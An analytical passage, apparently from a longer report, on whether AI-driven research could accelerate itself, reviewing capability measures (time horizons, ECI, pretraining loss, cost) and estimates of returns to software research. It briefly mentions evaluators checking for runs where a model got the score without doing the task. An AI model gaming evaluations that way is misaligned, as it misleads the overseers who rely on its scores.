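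Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects performance as the thing to measure, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For each task, the score is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from what the system practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant new information it received in training. Say two systems start with priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill on the same task. If the first needs 0.8 units of experience and the second needs 0.3, their priors and experience add up to 1.0 and 0.5, so the second is twice as intelligent by this measure. Chollet then averages over a chosen set of tasks, weighting each by how much people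 value it, and accepts that this choice is subjective.

By this definition, a model trained on ten times as much data as its predecessor could be much more skilled without being any more intelligent. The definition is also hard to apply to a series of ever better machines, because Chollet allows comparisons only at a level of skill that all the systems can reach. The successor ratio is therefore undefined at levels that only the successor can reach. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that tests built on this idea may end up measuring aptitude for one type of abstract puzzle. The feedback loop depends on how much good research an AI can do, however it acquired the skill. Learning efficiency still matters, because large experiments are expensive and a researcher who learns more from each one needs fewer.

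### Efficiency at a fixed level of performance

The economic models hold performance fixed and measure how cheaply AI can deliver it. The advantage of this scale is that a doubling has a definite meaning, because the same budget then buys twice as much of the same work. The threshold of one for the research return applies on this scale.

This is also why these models describe a growing supply of labour rather than greater intelligence. A thousandfold fall in cost gives a laboratory a thousand AI researchers for the price of one, but each is only as able as before. Ord regards such a "labour explosion" as something of a lower bound on what could happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more productive. He notes that there is still no model of an explosion of intelligence itself.

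Burtsev's capability measure, the logarithm of the fall in the cost of a fixed panel of research tasks, is of this kind. He holds prices constant, so that cheaper chips do not count as better AI, and takes a weighted average over the tasks:

x = Σ weight × ln(initial cost / current cost)

Suppose the panel has two tasks, debugging code and designing experiments, which each cost $100 at first. The cost of debugging then falls to $10 and that of design to $50. The improvement is 4.5-fold with equal weights, 8.5-fold if debugging has 90 per cent of the weight, and 2.3-fold if design does. The weights should reflect how much each task matters to AI research, which may change as some tasks become cheap.

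The type of average matters even more. If debugging became free and design still cost $100, Burtsev's measure would be infinite at any positive weight for debugging. But the bill for a laboratory that needed one unit of each would fall only from $200 to $100. In Ord's terms, the two measures are not similar, so one can reach a singularity while the other only doubles. An average of logarithms treats tasks as partial substitutes, whereas a total bill treats them all as indispensable, so choosing between them means making an assumption about bottlenecks. Burtsev presents his measure as a local one for research capability, not a universal measure of intelligence, and it works best for modest changes in cost across the whole panel.

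### A scale in bits

Hernández-Orallo tries to build a ratio scale for ability that does not depend on how people or current AI systems perform. In his test, a model has to continue sequences. The difficulty of a sequence depends on the length in bits of the shortest hint that lets a small reference model continue it correctly, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the reference model then takes. For one sequence, the hint was "US states in order of admission to the Union, in lowercase", which was 36 bits long. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to one half.

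Across 51 sequences and twelve models, success fell as this measure of difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The scale can also grade problems that no current model solves, which scores such as the ECI cannot do. But the results depend on the reference model. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept a fitted success rate above two thirds up to 69 bits, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite up to 59. With Phi-4, the order reversed, with Haiku reaching 59 bits and Flash-Lite 71. The sets of sequences were small and not identical, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

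Even a scale with a true zero, such as bits, does not settle whether progress is accelerating. Each additional bit doubles the search a problem requires, so a rise from 100 to 110 bits is a 10 per cent increase in ability but a roughly thousandfold increase in search. Hernández-Orallo recommends bits for quantifying the pace of AI progress, but steady exponential growth in search would be a straight line on that scale, just as it is in Elo points.

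### Another meaning of "growth rate"

*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) presents a formal measure in which growth is unrelated to progress over time. The paper describes a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both simultaneously choose 0 or 1. The predictor wins the round if the choices match, and the evader wins it if they differ. The predictor wins overall if, after some finite number of rounds, it matches the evader in every later round.

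Evaders that do more computation can be harder to predict, so Alexander and Hibbard rate a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it defeats grow as the game gets longer. A predictor that defeats every evader whose running time grows with the square of the number of rounds ranks below one that also defeats those whose running time doubles each round. Both predictors are fixed programs that keep their ratings without improving.

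Alexander and Hibbard prove that ordinary numbers cannot measure these growth rates well. Suppose faster-growing functions always received higher numbers, with no upper limit. One could then pick a first function rated above 1, a second above 2, and so on, and build another function that eventually outgrows them all. Its rating would have to exceed every whole number, which no ordinary number does. They suggest, more tentatively, that intelligence in general might have the same structure. If so, no single growth exponent could cover its whole range. But the proof concerns idealised programs that play forever, while real AI systems have finite costs and test scores that researchers can compare.

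## How fast measured capability is rising, and why systems are hard to compare

Researchers track AI progress mainly with four public measures: the length of the tasks that models can complete, an index that pools many benchmarks, how well models predict text, and the price of a fixed level of performance. All four improved quickly in 2026, and improvement on each of the first three has sped up at some point since 2024. None of the measures adjusts for the money, staff and computing power behind the models.

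### Time horizons

To measure time horizons, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent, which is a model plus the software that gives it tools, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to assuming that

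odds of success = (H / t)^b

Here t is the task's length, b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If H is four hours and b is 0.6, the agent succeeds on 70 per cent of one-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 16-hour tasks. It reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of 24 minutes or less.

In a four-hour horizon, the four hours refer to how long human testers need, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The testers are new to each task, so four hours is closer to what a new contractor would need than to what someone familiar with the code would.

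METR's early results, summarized in its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), showed the time horizon doubling every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025. Those two figures alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but they come from different sets of tasks.

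A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range by March 2025, which may have exaggerated the speed-up that METR first noticed in 2024. The later rise in time horizons, from one hour to 27 hours, was above that range.

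The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If both kinds doubled every 3.6 months, the gap would equal 19 to 24 months of progress. Work that needs judgement fits the method badly because no program can score it. METR included some of this work in its November update, asking models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

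### One score from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, between the first model that can do anything on them and the first that can do nearly everything. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many of them into one scale, which became the ECI. Their method treats each score as the result of a model's capability C, a benchmark's difficulty D and a slope *a*:

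expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of C, D and *a* that best fit all the known scores. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140, a hard one has a difficulty of 160, and the slope is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73 per cent on the easy benchmark and 27 per cent on the hard one. If one company reports only that easy score for its model and another reports only that hard score for its own, the index gives both models 150. This works as long as enough other models have scores on both benchmarks to establish the difference in difficulty.

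The scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with 166, roughly 12 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score from less than a year earlier.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40 per cent faster that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then tested the finding on the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, a mathematics index and a coding test called WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the rest. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

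On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep bending upwards did nearly as well, so the pace may have changed once or may still be accelerating. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted, but it also had only a year of results from before reasoning models.

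A single score also hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics alone but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Which model ranks higher overall depends on how many benchmarks of each kind go into the index. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

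### Predicting text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. To measure how well it has learned, developers test it on text that was not in its training data, note the probability it gave to each token that came next, and average the negative logarithms. This average is called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 per cent.

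*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's series. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own falling curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

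The factor of seven is in large part due to how flat the earlier line was. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the loss fell by 0.08 in about a year at most, at least half the pace of 2026. The decline then almost stopped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, differed little because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. Part of the change in 2026 may therefore be a return to improving pretraining.

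Some of the flat stretch may not be real. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A model with a loss of 0.90 would then score 0.95 without being any worse, which would cancel more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. Measuring loss per character would remove the problem. Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

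Pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, a large improvement.

No one knows how low the loss can go, but the floor is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37 per cent of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.5 and 48 per cent if it is 0.6, compared with 16 per cent if it were zero. Pachocki acknowledges that the floor is unknown and that companies are hard to compare. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a company could manipulate the number. For example, it could surely build an extremely capable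 model that never uses the letter Z, and that model would have a very high loss on ordinary text.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI's September 2026 study *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate for one test at one score can be very different from this average. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

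This measure is the closest of the four to the one in the economic models, but the price of using a model also reflects cheaper chips, competition and the company's profit margin, none of which is progress in software. It also leaves out new abilities. If a model solves problems that no earlier model could solve at any price, the cost of the old performance need not change.

Researchers usually isolate the contribution of software by estimating algorithmic efficiency in training. Epoch AI estimates that this efficiency grows several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Controlled experiments give firmer numbers, but at a much smaller scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public methods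 and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

### Rates without a common unit

| Measure | Recent change in a year | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 10 times longer | A success rate of 50 per cent |
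| ECI | At least 12 points higher | The estimated difficulty of each benchmark |
| Pretraining loss | 0.156 lower | The sample of text |
| Cost | 13 times lower | The benchmark score |

The table's figures for cost and time horizons are not directly comparable, so the larger figure for cost does not mean that cost is improving faster. A laboratory whose AI becomes 13 times cheaper can buy 13 times as much of the same work. A tenfold longer horizon lets it hand over longer tasks, but nobody knows how much more research that produces. METR notes in its list of limitations that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over, because an agent that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure then takes people longer to fix.

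Converting to percentages does not help either, because the same improvement gives different, equally correct percentages on different scales. At a loss of 0.8, a fall of 0.156 is about 20 per cent. The same change lowers perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, by 14 per cent and raises the typical probability of the right token by 17 per cent. Comparing the four measures would require knowing how much AI research each improvement adds, which has to be measured separately.

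### When the tests run out

A test cannot show how good a model is once the model gets almost everything right. In the ECI example, a rise in capability from 170 to 180 lifts the score on the easy benchmark only from 95 to 98 per cent, so a few faulty questions could hide the improvement. Time-horizon estimates have the same problem. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, quotes METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, going from the bottom of that interval to the top takes 13 months. By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

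The remedy is to write longer tasks, which is expensive. Having two people do each of fifty 32-hour tasks means paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work before any model is tested. Requiring high reliability multiplies the cost. METR estimates that measuring a horizon at 99 per cent success would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than one in a hundred faulty.

For the longest tasks, METR often has only an estimate of the human time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and their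 growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task, however, would change the growth rate. If faster people did the harder tasks, METR has understated the length of those tasks and the speed of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Replacing the tasks also makes new measurements harder to compare with old ones. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Some of the others were no longer available, and some, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that connects models to tools. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, which suggests that the change had little effect. This becomes less certain as tasks get longer. All of METR's earlier tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months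 involve other people, so a horizon of several months will depend on which kind of project the testers choose.

### Budgets, tools and training for the test

A model's score depends on how much computing it may use to answer. If it solves a problem on 20 per cent of its attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, it will solve the problem within ten attempts 89 per cent of the time. A company can therefore raise a score by spending more, without changing the model. METR limits the tokens and time for each run and checks that the limit was high enough. A fuller correction would repeat the whole test at many levels of spending and report performance at each. METR's *Notes* lists a July 2026 survey by Cunningham of measures that take spending into account.

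Measured capability also depends on the tools a model is given. METR chooses the software around each model and adjusts it on a small, separate set of tasks to remove failures unrelated to ability. This is fairer than giving every model the same set-up, since some models work badly with tools designed for others. But a comparison between 2024 and 2026 then includes two years of better tools, so isolating the effect of the model requires running the old model again with the new tools.

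Companies also train on tasks much like those in the tests. Any task that a program can score can serve as practice for reinforcement learning, and almost all the benchmarks in these measures consist of such tasks. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to check. One alternative, included in the same list of METR notes, is to have people judge the work. Software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code from recent agents that passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's, all at 80 per cent success. The tasks differ, so the ratios don't measure error, but they are a reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length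 of an ordinary research project.

Scoring by people costs far more than scoring by a program and takes longer. Even with automatic scoring, a METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because reviewers must look for runs in which the model got the score without doing the task.

### Release dates and internal dates

Public trends date each model by its release, but the company may have had the model for months by then. Suppose capability rises tenfold a year inside a company, and over two years the company cuts the wait before release from six months to two. Outsiders see a hundredfold improvement in 20 months instead of 24, and calculate a rate of nearly 16-fold a year. If companies held their best models back for longer, the public trend would slow even if internal progress continued at the same rate.

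More frequent releases can have a similar effect, because each new record appears sooner after the model became possible. Epoch AI dealt with this by drawing a line between successive record-holders and analysing the line's value on every day, and it reached the same conclusions. Only the companies can correct for the wait before release, by publishing when they finished each model and how it scored. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Anthropic has been more guarded. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the ECI scores of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic removed from it most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

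### Why a steeper curve is not enough

Even with perfect tests and complete records, the capability curves would not show whether progress accelerates by itself. That depends on what would happen if staff, money and computing power stayed fixed, and all three have been growing rapidly.

The Jones equation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that people do all the research and the research return is 0.8. Once growth has settled, technology grows 0.8 times as fast as research effort. If effort doubles every year, technology improves 1.74-fold a year. If an investment boom makes effort quadruple every year instead, technology improves 3.03-fold a year. The line on a logarithmic graph becomes twice as steep, much like the change that Epoch AI found in the ECI, even though in this example AI contributes nothing to the research and the return stays below one. The opposite error is also possible,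 because a severe shortage of chips could flatten the curve and hide the feedback when the return is above one.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that companies can also steepen the curve for a while by shifting computing power to reinforcement learning. Suppose total computing power grows fourfold a year, and over two years a company raises the share used for reinforcement learning from 1 to 50 per cent. The computing power for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. The share cannot rise 50-fold again, so after that, computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total. For this reason, the post predicted that time horizons would return to a slower pace of growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's figure of 3.6 months shows that they had not done so by November 2026.

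The timing is weak evidence about whether AI's help with research caused these accelerations. The 2024 acceleration came before coding agents were widely used, so reasoning models and reinforcement learning explain it better than AI's help does. Pretraining loss began falling faster in 2026, when AI was already writing much of the laboratories' code. AI's help could have contributed to that, but so could larger training runs, better data or more effort put into pretraining, and a graph of the loss would look the same in each case.

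Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by using the ECI to estimate how much each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research. In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining if each point raises productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate is 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents. They derived it from reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, so its accuracy depends on those reports.

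## Estimates from the history of research effort and progress

Past research offers another way to estimate whether the return on AI research, λ/β, is above or below one, without relying on reports from engineers. We can calculate this return by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it, without knowing λ or β separately.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this estimate for computer algorithms of every kind. On problems with large datasets, the median family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year, doubling in efficiency every 2.8 years. In the United States, programming jobs rose about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and master's degrees in computer science about 20-fold. From these figures, Forethought estimates that the workforce grew roughly 7 per cent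 a year, doubling about every ten years. Efficiency thus doubled about 3.6 times for each doubling of the workforce. Forethought gets about 4 because it divides the percentages directly.

Forethought rightly puts little trust in this figure. Most programmers never try to improve an algorithm. Also, nearly half the families of algorithms hardly improved, so the median family is just outside that group, and a slightly different selection of families could have given a return near zero.

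The method also works only if growth is steady. Suppose the true return is 0.8 and the growth rate of research effort suddenly halves. Efficiency keeps growing at its old rate for a while, because the number of researchers has not fallen, so dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort at that point gives 1.6. If the growth rate of effort had doubled, the same calculation would give 0.4.

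### Five kinds of software

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the most careful estimates, which come from a 2024 study. The study's best data concern Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Stockfish's developers estimate how many Elo points each update adds, and Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes.

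The other four fields had no such record. For each, Epoch AI had one average growth rate of efficiency over several years, and it measured effort by the number of people publishing relevant papers. It started with a wide range of possible values for λ and β and used that growth rate to narrow the range.

The last column of the table, calculated from each estimate, shows how many times as much research each doubling of efficiency needs as the one before. If AI did the research, each doubling of efficiency would double the number of researchers, so progress would speed up only where this figure is below two.

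| Field | Measure of effort | Research return | Work for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 1.9 times |
| Image recognition | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 1.5 times |
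| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.2 times |

None of these results shows whether the value for its field is above or below one. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12. The 90 per cent interval for image recognition, based on data from 2012 to 2022, is 0.8 to 2.4.

Epoch AI and Forethought read the same table differently. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess because it has the best data, and calls the result weak evidence against acceleration. Forethought gives most weight to image recognition because it is closest to today's AI, and starts from 1.4. The chess measure of effort also partly includes growth in computing power, an advantage that neither organisation mentions. It counts tests, each of which uses computer time as well as someone's idea, whereas a count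 of authors leaves out computing power.

Software looks unusual compared with the economy as a whole. Economists estimated a return of 0.32 for the United States economy, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the work. At 0.25, each doubling of productivity takes 16 times as much research as the last. Computer hardware is at the high end. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips that run AI. Both are measured against research spending and may be too high.

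### What the counts leave out

The growth rate of efficiency is uncertain enough to change whether the estimated return is above or below one. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition uses a doubling of training efficiency every nine months. OpenAI measured the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found that it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. With the same growth in the number of authors, the slower rate would lower a return of 1.4 to 0.8. For language models, Forethought reports a doubling time of eight months, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 14. Even if research effort were known exactly, a return of 1 at eight months would become 1.6 at five months and 0.57 at 14.

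The calculation also assumes that software has improved at a constant rate. Reasoning models may have accelerated that improvement, and averaging over a longer period would make the change harder to see.

Counts of papers or staff miss ideas that come from outside the field. For example, today's language models rely on residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of a network. These came largely from work on image recognition, so a count of language papers leaves out the people who developed them. Counting only the staff of AI companies similarly leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies. Including it would therefore lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimated return.

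Neither count includes the cost of better data. In Patel and Han's experiments, data accounted for more of the gain in training efficiency than model design did. If companies paid outside experts to write much of that data, some of the apparently high return on research came from that spending instead.

The largest omission is computing power for experiments, and OpenAI's growth shows how much it matters. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. Taking natural logarithms gives growth rates of 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1.

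Combining staff and computing into one measure of effort requires a weight for each. In a competitive market, an input's weight should equal its share of spending. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing for research, which gives computing a weight of 0.59. Counting only research staff, and including stock given to employees and a wider range of research costs, raises that weight to about 0.75. The table uses a weight of two thirds for computing.

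| Treatment of computing power | Calculation | Research return |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, so that only staff count | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Included as an input, and still growing | 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) | 0.96 |
| Included, but fixed from now on | 0.96 × ⅓ | 0.32 |

Only the bottom row applies to self-sustaining acceleration, because that definition holds computing power fixed. When labour is the only input that grows, it contributes only its one-third share. The same correction would bring the estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and linear programming below one, but the estimate for SAT solvers would stay slightly above one. The correction assumes that labour and computing power combine as a product, as in the middle case of the formula for two inputs, and that better software does not reduce the computing power experiments need.

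Growing computing power can also inflate the measure of progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) questions how much of the measured progress in algorithms is independent of scale. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed to train a small model but cuts it 20-fold for a model a thousand times larger. A laboratory that adopts the method and then builds models a thousand times larger will record a further tenfold gain in efficiency without improving the method. These gains would stop if computing power stopped growing. If they made up half of the measured growth in efficiency, the return on research would be half the usual estimate.

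### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

Forethought tries to correct for several of these problems. In March 2025, it raised the historical figures to a best guess of 1 to 4, then cut that to 0.5 to 2 because computing power would stay fixed. Its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025) gives a number for each adjustment.

| Step | Adjustment | Research return |
|---|---|---|
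| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first increase treats a gain in ability as if it were more researchers. A laboratory can use a doubling of training efficiency to train a better model, and Forethought asks how many doublings of the number of AI researchers would be equally useful. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 instead of 2 would give a final result of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would give about 1.5.

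The factor of 9/16 compares the two doubling times for image recognition. When larger computers become available, researchers can look for methods that work only at the new scale, where nobody has yet made the easy gains. OpenAI's 16-month figure largely excludes these gains because it holds performance fixed. The factor corrects for the problem that Gundlach and colleagues raise, but its size is based on image recognition alone.

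For the last step, Forethought assumes that AI software could become about ten billion times better before it reaches its limits, and that the return falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement, reaching zero at the limits. Three of these tenfold improvements would happen by 2030, reducing the return from 1.7 to 1.2. Nobody knows where the limits are or whether the return would fall evenly.

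Forethought then assumes that the value lies between 0.4 and 3.6 and spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. This puts about 58 per cent of the probability above one, which gives its estimate of a roughly 60 per cent chance of acceleration. Leaving out the increase for improvements after pretraining would lower the central estimate to 0.83 and the chance to about 41 per cent.

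Forethought's cut of a quarter for computing power also looks small, because its own model gives labour and computing power equal weight. If computing power for experiments grew as fast as the number of researchers, it was responsible for half of the historical progress, and the return should fall by half. The final estimate would then be about 0.8. Forethought justifies the smaller cut by arguing that the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown. If those are the experiments that matter, more experiments cannot explain past progress, but automated researchers would also struggle without them.

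An alternative calculation counts only gains in how efficiently a trained model runs, not gains in ability. Strictly, the threshold of one applies to this quantity. Forethought estimates its return at 1 to 2, without applying the three downward adjustments from its main estimate. Together, those adjustments would reduce the return to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for a return above one therefore depends heavily on how much research a more capable AI adds, which is the least well-measured part of the calculation.

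Even with a return of 1.2, the acceleration is mild. Forethought expects software progress to speed up immediately when AI takes over research, by a factor of 2 to 32, with 8 as the central figure. After that, progress keeps accelerating until the return drops to one, which happens when software is a sixth of the way to its limits, measured in factors of ten. With every parameter at its central value, the pace by then is at most about a third faster than just after the handover. Most of the speed-up in the paper's forecast therefore comes from the initial jump. The forecast gives a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress will fit into one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten will.

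### Can researchers replace computing power?

The right correction for computing power depends on how well labour can replace it. Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity of substitution, σ, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It is the percentage change in the ratio of computing power to staff when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. The two are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. Forethought's value of −0.2 for ρ corresponds to a σ of 0.83.

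Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is zero, a company minimizing its costs uses no more computing per researcher than before. If σ is one, the company uses ten times as much, and if σ is 2.58, it uses about 380 times as much.

Whitfill and Wu's first calculation gave 2.58, which would mean that researchers and computing power are very good substitutes. Their second calculation replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest model, and gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

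The two calculations give opposite results because the price of computing fell while the price of a full-scale experiment rose. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest training run uses a thousand times as much of it, that run costs a hundred times as much. Over these years, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. The first calculation uses the price of computing, which was falling, so the growing share is what one would expect if computing could replace staff. The second uses the price of a full-scale experiment. Since that price was rising, the same growth in spending is what one would expect if the companies could not do without such experiments.

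The second result has a serious weakness. The companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same for every company in every year. The calculation also uses training computing to explain part of the variation in research computing per employee. Because the two kinds of computing are assumed to be proportional, nearly all the variation can be explained without prices, which may be why prices seem to have so little effect. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

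The first result is not secure either. The estimate stays above one when it uses only DeepMind, whose wage data are best (2.30), and when it leaves out 2024, in case AI was already helping with research (2.64). But another way of calculating the price of computing gives 0.89, which is below one but too close to it to tell the two apart. The data also have only 27 yearly observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research.

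Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. The first has better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of the largest model should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. The study supports treating the question as open more than it supports either answer. It also treats all researchers as equally good, so it cannot show whether a more capable researcher would need fewer experiments.

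### Naam's case for diminishing returns

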